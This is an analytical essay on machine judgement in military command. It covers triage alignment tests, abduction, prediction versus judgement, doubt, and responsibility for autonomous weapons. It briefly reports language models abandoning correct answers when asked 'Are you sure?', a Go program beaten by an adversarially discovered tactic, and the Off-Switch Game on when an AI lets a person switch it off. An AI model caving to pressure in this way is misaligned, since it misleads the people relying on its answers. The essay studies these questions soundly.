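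DARPA proposed measuring how closely a computer program's decisions match those of a person whom others trust. It planned to record the choices that medical professionals and programs made in the same emergencies, then show them to other professionals without revealing who or what had made each choice. These professionals would say which decision-maker they would be willing to let decide for them.

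Hiding the source of a decision is clearly better than asking people whether they trust machines. But willingness to delegate measures trust, and people can trust a bad adviser, as many participants did in the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues. DARPA's evaluators would at least know medicine, but they would still judge a decision by how sensible it looked.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) takes a related approach to medical triage, using emergencies that often have no right answer. Each choice reflects a high or low level of some attribute, such as aversion to risk, fairness or sticking to protocol. A tester tells the model which attribute to display and how strongly, then checks whether it picks the matching choice. *ALIGN* (2025) uses the same emergencies and gives the example of a thief and a person who was hurt trying to stop him. When the model was told to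 give great weight to what people deserve, it first treated the person who had tried to stop the thief.

This test shows whether a commander can make a machine decide as a particular kind of person would, which is useful if it has to decide without him. It cannot show which kind of person he should choose, because a machine that follows any such instruction perfectly would follow an unfair one as closely as a fair one.

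People also disagree with themselves, which limits how high a machine can score. If a medic who sees the same case a month later chooses differently 15 per cent of the time, a machine cannot be expected to match him much more than 85 per cent of the time. Testers should therefore show the medics some cases twice.

Disagreement between experts can also help to test whether a machine abstains when it should. Suppose ten medics split evenly over one casualty, but nine of them agree about another. A machine that must always choose will give an equally definite answer in both cases. If the machine can abstain, testers can check whether it passes cases like the first to a person more often than cases like the second.

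## Whether a machine can exercise judgement

A tester can count how often a machine passes doubtful cases to a person. Several writers argue that no such count could show that the machine has judgement, because it lacks something judgement requires. They disagree about whether it lacks a form of reasoning, a set of values, real doubt or the moral standing to decide who dies. There is also a practical worry that even if a machine judged well, its commander could not tell.

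### The argument from abduction

Logicians distinguish three ways of reaching a conclusion, which the tanks leaving the village can illustrate. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If the bridge can't carry more than 40 tonnes and each tank weighs 46, the tanks can't cross it. Induction extends a pattern. If the enemy left mines behind in nine of his last ten withdrawals, he has probably left some here. Abduction looks for an explanation of something surprising. The tanks are leaving a strong position that nobody has attacked, which would make sense if the enemy's fuel supply had failed, so perhaps it has.

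The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who named abduction, thought that it gives only a reason to suspect that an explanation is true. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) distinguishes Peirce's abduction from inference to the best explanation, which Gilbert Harman popularised in 1965. In Harman's version, one compares possible explanations and accepts the one that would best explain the evidence. Thinking of an explanation and choosing between explanations are different skills, and a machine might have one without the other.

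Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We’ll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, argue from these distinctions that machines are unfit for command:

1. War demands decisions based on abduction.
2. Machine learning relies on induction.
3. Neither form of reasoning can do the other's work, however much data or computing power developers add.
4. Machine learning will therefore always be of limited use in command, in tactics as well as in strategy.

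The danger raised in this argument is real. A program trained on past withdrawals will interpret this one based on them, and if the enemy has invented a new trick, the past withdrawals won't contain it. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) makes a similar point about intelligence work in general, that predictions drawn from an enemy's doctrine and recent operations can't anticipate when the enemy will act unconventionally. Gallitelli's examples are the German offensives that began in 1939 and Ukraine's resistance in February 2022. But both surprised many experienced people who were free to use abduction, so they show that novelty is hard to foresee and don't show that people have a method for foreseeing it.

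The argument's weakest step is inferring what a machine can do from how developers trained it. Evolution shaped the human brain without reasoning, yet the brain can reason. An ordinary computer follows fixed rules, which resembles deduction, but it can run a program that performs induction. A network trained by induction might likewise suggest an explanation, work out what else would be true if the explanation were right, and request that evidence. The medical system that Nori and colleagues built did this with published cases.

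Hunter and Bowen could answer that such a system merely recombines explanations from its training text. But commanders also explain new events with ideas from books and earlier battles, so the question is whether a machine can recombine explanations well enough to account for new events. Experiments can test this, and the results so far are mixed. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey that also tested a range of models, concludes that abduction in language models remains at an early stage. *AbductionBench* (Salimi and Doagoye Tehrani, 2026) covered generating explanations, choosing between them, revising them and deciding what evidence to seek. Having a model write out its reasoning did not always help, and within a set of problems, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy, perhaps because harder problems take longer. One system, Jev, matched or beat small language models at choosing between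 explanations of brief evidence but fell far behind on longer cases, which are the kind a headquarters mostly has.

The board game Go provides evidence for both sides. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against one of the strongest Go programs. He slowly surrounded a large group of its stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere, a plan that a competent human opponent would probably have noticed. The program had become far better than people at normal play without learning to recognise this threat. However, Pelrine had learned the tactic from another program, which discovered it by playing more than a million games against the first.

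An endnote to *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general* calls undecidability "the biggest hurdle we identify". A problem is undecidable if no single procedure can solve every instance of it. The paper cites a proof that no general procedure can work out the outcome of every position in the card game Magic: The Gathering. War is less orderly than a card game, so it may well contain undecidable problems too. But people and programs can still play Magic well, because good play doesn't require a procedure that handles every position. Human generals can't solve undecidable problems either, and this doesn't make them worse at their jobs.

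Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the US Army War College, takes almost the opposite view to Hunter and Bowen, arguing that AI is particularly valuable for supporting abduction. He imagines a program that notices enemy vehicles spread too widely for defence and too irregularly for attack. Soldiers suggest that the formation is a feint or is protecting something valuable, such as air defences, and the program searches other reports for signs of either. The program finds the surprising fact and helps to test the explanations, but the soldiers think of them. The example is therefore compatible with a weaker version of Hunter and Bowen's argument, in which machines still need people to suggest what nobody has suggested before. This version depends on how well machines perform, so it could become false as they improve. The version that appeals to logic alone would hold however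 much machines improved, but it does not follow from the way developers train them.

### Prediction and judgement

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, also expect people to remain essential in war, but they accept that machines are getting better at part of the work. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, which includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting an attack. Judgement means specifying how good or bad each outcome would be (its payoff). In the example of the unidentified aircraft, the 0.75 probability that it is hostile is a prediction, and the captain's view that a wrongful attack is twice as bad as wrongly holding fire is a judgement.

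Their sense of judgement is narrower than the one used so far. It excludes, for instance, deciding which report to believe, which they would count as prediction. It is also broader in one respect, since it includes a payoff that a clerk could look up in a table.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that machine learning will make human judgement more valuable to armed forces. When something becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever goes with it, as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, so armed forces will make more predictions, and for each one somebody must decide what the possible outcomes are worth. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that war often lacks the good data and clear judgements that make machine prediction useful in business. The table shows which tasks they would give to machines.

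| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Goals are easy to define | Automate, as in logistics and administration | Risky to automate, because a weapon may hit the wrong target |
| Goals are hard to define | Combine people and machines, as in intelligence and planning | Rely on people, as in strategy and command |

If a commander can specify the payoffs in advance, one judgement can govern thousands of automated decisions, and power moves to the top of the organisation. Otherwise, the people who see each prediction have to judge it, and even junior soldiers will need to understand the politics of the war.

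Data are sometimes more plentiful than the table suggests. By late 2024, according to Reuters, a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of drone video from the war with Russia. But an enemy can make old data useless by changing methods. Lindsay's later *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) describes how the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable only when people repair it in use. During the Vietnam War, programmers left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs, and nobody could test the software beforehand against decoys whose characteristics the enemy had kept secret.

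Better prediction does not always make judgement more valuable. Suppose one officer thinks a wrongful attack on the aircraft is twice as bad as wrongly holding fire, and another thinks it is half as bad. The first should attack only if the probability that the aircraft is hostile is above 0.67, and the second only if it is above 0.33. If all they know is that one such aircraft in five is hostile, both will hold fire, so they needn't settle their disagreement. If a program estimates the probability for this aircraft at 0.5, they must settle it. If a perfect program identified the aircraft with certainty, they would agree again. The value of deciding between their payoffs therefore rises at first as prediction improves, and then falls. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb found a different limit using a mathematical model in which working out a payoff takes effort. In that model, prediction and judgement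 increase each other's value only as long as judgement is not too difficult.

A captain who was certain that the aircraft was hostile would also face new questions, such as whether to shoot it down after it had turned for home if doing so might widen the war. Goldfarb and Lindsay are probably right that armed forces will face more choices of this kind, even if better prediction removes some old ones.

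Johnson is more pessimistic about machines than Goldfarb and Lindsay, who match the orient step of Boyd's loop to prediction and expect machines to do some of the predicting. Johnson thinks orientation is the step that most needs human experience and culture, so he doubts that machines can reliably help commanders with prediction, let alone judgement.

### Machines that infer what a commander wants

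Goldfarb and Lindsay's division assumes that people supply the payoffs. In an interview published by Georgia Tech, Lindsay left open whether this will last, asking when people would automate judgement, or whether some components of it "cannot be automated".

Machines can already infer some payoffs. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described methods for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's actions and infers what goals would make them sensible. A language model does something similar with an ordinary instruction. If an officer asks it for the fastest route for a convoy, it will usually avoid minefields without being told to. Armies expect the same of people. Under mission command, a commander states his purpose and leaves subordinates to work out the details, so they often have to infer what he would want.

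A program can also act on doubt about those aims. Suppose a brigade commander has ordered his forces to hold a village, and a planning program considers destroying a nearby bridge. Destroying it would be worth 2 to the commander if he doesn't need the bridge and −3 if he wants it for an advance next week. The program puts the chance that he doesn't need it at 0.7. Destroying it without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3, or 0.5. If the program asks and the commander knows his plans, it will destroy the bridge only when he doesn't need it, which has an expected value of 0.7 × 2, or 1.4. It should therefore ask unless the delay would reduce that value by more than 0.9. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) to show that a machine unsure of a person's aims can have a reason to let that person switch it off.

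This weakens the division, because part of what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgement becomes a prediction about a person. Some judgement remains, however. If the commander has never thought about the bridge, no record of his behaviour can show what he wants, because he hasn't decided. He might decide differently after a night's sleep or a conversation with the mayor. Even a perfect forecast of what he would choose doesn't show that he ought to choose it. A government may also want him to make the choice because it appointed him and can dismiss him. Inferring aims can reduce how many questions a machine has to ask people, but it can't settle who is entitled to answer them.

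### Real and pretended doubt

A different objection accepts that machines calculate well but denies that they ever doubt. Its premises come from several philosophers:

1. To doubt is to find that something one relies on may be wrong, in a world where being wrong matters to one.
2. Nothing matters to a machine, and it relies on nothing in this sense.
3. A machine can therefore produce the words and calculations of doubt, but it cannot doubt.

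Peirce distinguished real doubt from pretended doubt. In 1868 he objected to the exercise of doubting everything at once, and wrote that we should not pretend to doubt in philosophy "what we do not doubt in our hearts". A person who really doubts has a positive reason, such as a surprise that upset a belief he was acting on. *The Fixation of Belief* (1877) describes doubt as an uneasy state that people struggle to escape by inquiring until they reach a belief, and says that merely turning a statement into a question does not produce this struggle.

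Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, argues that judgement requires caring about the world. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes reckoning, the kind of calculation computers excel at, from judgement, which he describes as deliberate thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. A system that judges is committed to describing the world correctly and will abandon its descriptions if they don't fit. A classifier that labels a vehicle "tank" doesn't care whether there is a tank, or whether "tank" and "lorry" are useful categories for the situation. Smith was writing about existing methods and proposals for extending them, and he did not claim that a machine with judgement could never be built.

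In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus argued that people recognise what is relevant because they have bodies, needs and practical skills, and that nobody can write all of this down as rules. In a 1980 report for the US Air Force, he and his brother Stuart described five stages of skill. A novice follows rules, while an expert sees what to do without consulting any. The fire officer who credited a sixth sense for getting his crew out of a burning house would be a good example of such an expert.

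Dreyfus was largely right about the rule-based programs of his day. His argument is weaker against networks that learn from examples, because they can also acquire skills that nobody has written down. He and his brother answered that a network may learn the wrong thing. They described one that had apparently learned to spot tanks in a forest but had actually learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. The story may be a legend, since nobody seems to have found a record of the experiment, but researchers have documented similar mistakes.

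The functional reply is that a machine doubts if it lowers its confidence for good reasons, holds back, looks for the evidence that would settle the question and changes its plan, whatever it is like inside. The definition of doubt applied to commanders is also functional, since it depends on what they do next. A machine that meets it therefore doubts by definition, but this only settles how to use the word and doesn't refute Smith or Dreyfus.

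Peirce's account of belief supports the functional view. He held that a belief is a habit of action, so a change in belief should show in what one does. His distinction between real and pretended doubt also applies well to machines, without any appeal to feelings. A language model that drops a correct answer because someone asks "Are you sure?" has no positive reason to doubt it. When Payne's models wrote about their own weaknesses and then carried on as before, nothing they relied on had changed. Both are cases of pretended doubt. A program that grounds a drone because two of its sensors disagree has a reason for doubt and acts on it. Pretended doubt can still be useful, as in a pre-mortem. Peirce wrote in 1878 that feigned hesitancy plays a great part in scientific inquiry, having caught himself comparing trains he never meant to take while he waited at a station.

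The functional view can seem too generous, because by that standard even a simple tracking filter doubts its own predictions. Arguably, though, the filter can doubt only an aircraft's position, and not, for example, whether it should be tracking that aircraft at all. A commander can question the evidence, the plan, the categories his staff use and the purpose of the operation. The important difference between them is then the range of things each can doubt, which testers can try to measure.

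The two sides also make different predictions. If Smith and Dreyfus are right, machines that have no stake in the world should keep failing when a task stops making sense, for example by continuing to plan an attack on a village whose defenders have surrendered. If machines stop failing in this way, the remaining disagreement will be about whether anything matters to them. The answer might greatly affect whether a machine should decide to kill, even though it would have little effect on whether the brigade takes the village.

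It may also be a mistake to consider the machine apart from the people who use it. Pfaff draws on the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation aboard a ship and concluded that the crew, charts and instruments did the thinking together. A headquarters might likewise doubt as a whole, when software flags a conflict between two accounts and an officer who will bear the consequences decides to investigate. Pfaff also cites an objection by Ronald Giere and Barton Moffatt, who accept that such systems can produce knowledge but say that only people can hold it. Either way, the headquarters will doubt only if someone acts on what the software flags.

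### Hesitation and responsibility before killing

George Orwell fought in the Spanish Civil War and later described an enemy soldier who ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot and had other things on his mind, but said that he held fire partly because of the trousers. He wrote that a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature". The law allowed Orwell to shoot, and he hesitated because he was reluctant to kill the man, not because he doubted that the man was an enemy.

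Some philosophers think this kind of hesitation has a value that better accuracy can't replace. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), Peter Asaro argues that killing someone is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether to do it, so killings by autonomous weapons are arbitrary even if the weapons pick the right targets. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz question the assumption that unemotional killing is more humane. They point out that some of the worst atrocities were systematic and bureaucratic, and argue that autonomous weapons encourage systematic killing by reducing people to objects for processing. They also fear that the people who use such weapons will lose the habit of moral restraint.

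Robert Sparrow's objection concerns what happens after a wrongful killing. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he argues as follows:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers of a highly autonomous weapon could not foresee or control its choices, so it would be unfair to blame them.
3. The commander who sent it could not control its choices either.
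4. Nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

The obvious reply to the argument from hesitation is that people don't hesitate reliably. At My Lai in March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of survivors and had them flown to safety. His intervention is among the best examples of something a person can do that a weapon can't, but most of the soldiers on the ground did not refuse. Arkin's case for robots that can risk holding fire starts from this kind of record.

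Putting a person in charge of each strike does not guarantee hesitation either. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted an intelligence officer who said that he had spent 20 seconds on each target marked by a program called Lavender during the war in Gaza. The Israeli army disputed this account of how it used the program. If the officer's description is accurate, he decided on each target without the consideration that Asaro has in mind.

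Older weapons are a problem for Asaro's argument too. A gunner who shells a wood doesn't consider each man in it. Asaro could answer that a person still chose to shell that wood at that time. But a person also chooses to launch an autonomous weapon, so the cases differ only in how closely that choice determines who will die. A commander who sends a weapon to destroy tanks in one field during the next ten minutes has determined almost as much as the gunner, while one who sends it to hunt for a month across a province has determined very little. On this view, the argument supports strict limits on area, time and type of target more clearly than it supports a complete ban. Asaro and his allies would reply that some human attention is owed to each person killed, and evidence about error rates cannot show whether they are right.

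The reply to Sparrow is that people who deploy a weapon can be responsible for deploying it, even if they couldn't predict what it would do. A man who releases a dangerous dog in a playground is to blame if it bites someone, even though the dog chose whom to bite. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior person could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does, as a condition of using it. This would give the public someone to hold to account, and give that person a strong reason to ask how the weapon had performed in tests. Sparrow's worry about fairness applies most to a lieutenant who has to use a weapon he neither chose nor understands, and much less to the minister or general who approved it.

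Such an agreement works only if everyone can tell which decisions the machine made. *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making* warns that unclear boundaries between recommending and acting create gaps in accountability that current military doctrine does not close. Responsibility can also be lost when no autonomous weapon is involved. At Minab, several people missed chances to correct the database over the years, and others higher up made the formal decision to strike. A force can reduce the problem by recording who set the weapon's limits and its threshold for firing, what they knew about its errors, and who could have stopped it. This record would help an investigator identify who should answer for a death, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks a person should have hesitated first.

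### Good plans that a commander cannot follow

Even if all these objections fail and a machine judges better than generals, its commander must still decide which of its plans to accept. Hill and Blair (2025) argue in *Alien Oracles* that the most valuable machine plans will be ones that no person would have thought of, and that these will also be the hardest to understand. The machine can produce an explanation, but this may be reassuring while having little to do with how it reached the plan, and nobody will have time to check it. The commander may therefore lose to an enemy who trusts his machines if he accepts only the plans he understands, but he will eventually accept a disastrous plan if he accepts them all.

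Hill and Blair compare this with the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in the American Civil War. General Ulysses Grant proposed to march deep into Confederate territory without secure supply lines and attack the city from the rear. General William Sherman, his subordinate, thought that an enemy would be glad to manoeuvre for a year to get Grant into such a position. He obeyed anyway, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair also cite a move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took it for a mistake, but it proved pivotal.

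Neither example shows that a commander should trust plans he can't follow. Pfaff suggests that Grant's decision may have been a gamble under political pressure, and we rarely hear about the generals who took similar gambles and lost their armies. Sherman also understood Grant's plan but disagreed with it, and he knew and trusted Grant. The AlphaGo example differs from war because a game of Go soon has a winner, while even the result of a campaign may not show whether the plan was good. As Pfaff points out, a plan can fail and still have been the best available, or succeed for reasons its maker never considered.

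Some invented figures show what a commander can learn from a plan looking wrong to him. Suppose a program produces 1,000 plans.

| | Plans | Share that look wrong to the commander | Number that look wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Ordinary but sound | 930 | 5% | About 47 |
| Bad | 50 | 60% | 30 |

About 93 plans look wrong. Roughly a third of them are bad, compared with 5 per cent of all plans, so his unease is some evidence that a plan is bad. But about one in six is brilliant, compared with 2 per cent of all plans, and half are merely sound. If he rejects every plan that looks wrong, he avoids 30 bad plans and loses 16 brilliant ones. He should investigate these plans rather than reject them all, but that is hard if he can't see how they are supposed to work.

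Soldiers seem to expect this difficulty. Thom Hawkins, who manages AI projects for the US Army, reports in an article for the Modern War Institute that one soldier expected to be "punched in the face" if he told his commander that the computer had recommended a plan. Hawkins cites research that lists reliability and understandability among the causes of trust. A language model can do poorly on both, because it may answer the same question differently each time and its user can't predict what it will do. Hawkins suggests letting officers question a plan and develop it with the machine.

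Hill and Blair want to replace understanding with independent checks. Just as field artillery crews fire only when separately calculated aiming data agree, several independently developed programs could examine the same military problem. The commander would have good grounds to trust a plan on which the programs agree, and people would investigate any disagreement. This would catch many errors, provided the programs don't share training data that leads them all to the same mistake.

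However, the method would have trouble with the plans that Hill and Blair most want to rescue. Two crews who calculate how to hit the same hill are solving a problem with a right answer, but several generals planning to take Vicksburg probably would not have converged on Grant's plan. Programs that have to agree before a plan goes forward will likewise favour the obvious one. An unusual plan would go to a person for investigation, and he would still have to judge it himself. It would be better to have the other programs look for flaws in the plan than try to reproduce it. Finding a flaw in a plan is often easier than inventing one, just as a mathematician can check a proof that he could never have found.

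Pfaff explains why a good record is not enough either. Identifying a vehicle is what the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call a puzzle, a problem with an answer that more data can help to find. An enemy's intention is a mystery, which more data may not resolve. A program's success with puzzles is little evidence of how it will handle mysteries, and its past success with mysteries may not carry over to a new enemy. Pfaff would judge the whole arrangement of people, software and data by how well it fits its surroundings, that is, whether it makes the battlefield easier to understand, helps people form plausible explanations and improves with feedback. He also supports "cognitive resonance", a measure of how closely a system's recommendations match the preferences and expectations of the person who decides. This could make matters worse, because a machine that scored highly would seldom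 propose anything that surprised its commander.

Explanations may also be more useful than Hill and Blair allow. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed its answers to 27 students who had studied machine learning, and ten trusted it. They then showed the students that the parts of each picture that had determined the answer were patches of snow, and only three still trusted the classifier. The explanation was enough to expose a bad reason, although it did not describe everything the network had calculated. A campaign plan is far more complicated than a photograph, so this is only modest evidence that explanations would help a commander.

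A commander can also check a plan's assumptions without following the reasoning behind it, much as staffs already do with their own plans. If the program lists what its plan depends on, he can send someone to check whether those conditions hold. He can ask which early signs would show that the plan is failing, and prepare a way to back out. Grant's officers could have done the same without sharing his confidence.

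How much the commander needs to understand depends on what the plan involves. He may reasonably send a battalion down an odd road because a program with a good record recommends it, as long as he can recall the battalion if the early signs are bad. He needs more than the program's record to justify destroying a building. Under the law, he is expected to verify that the building is a military target and to weigh the harm to civilians, and he can do neither if he relies only on that record.
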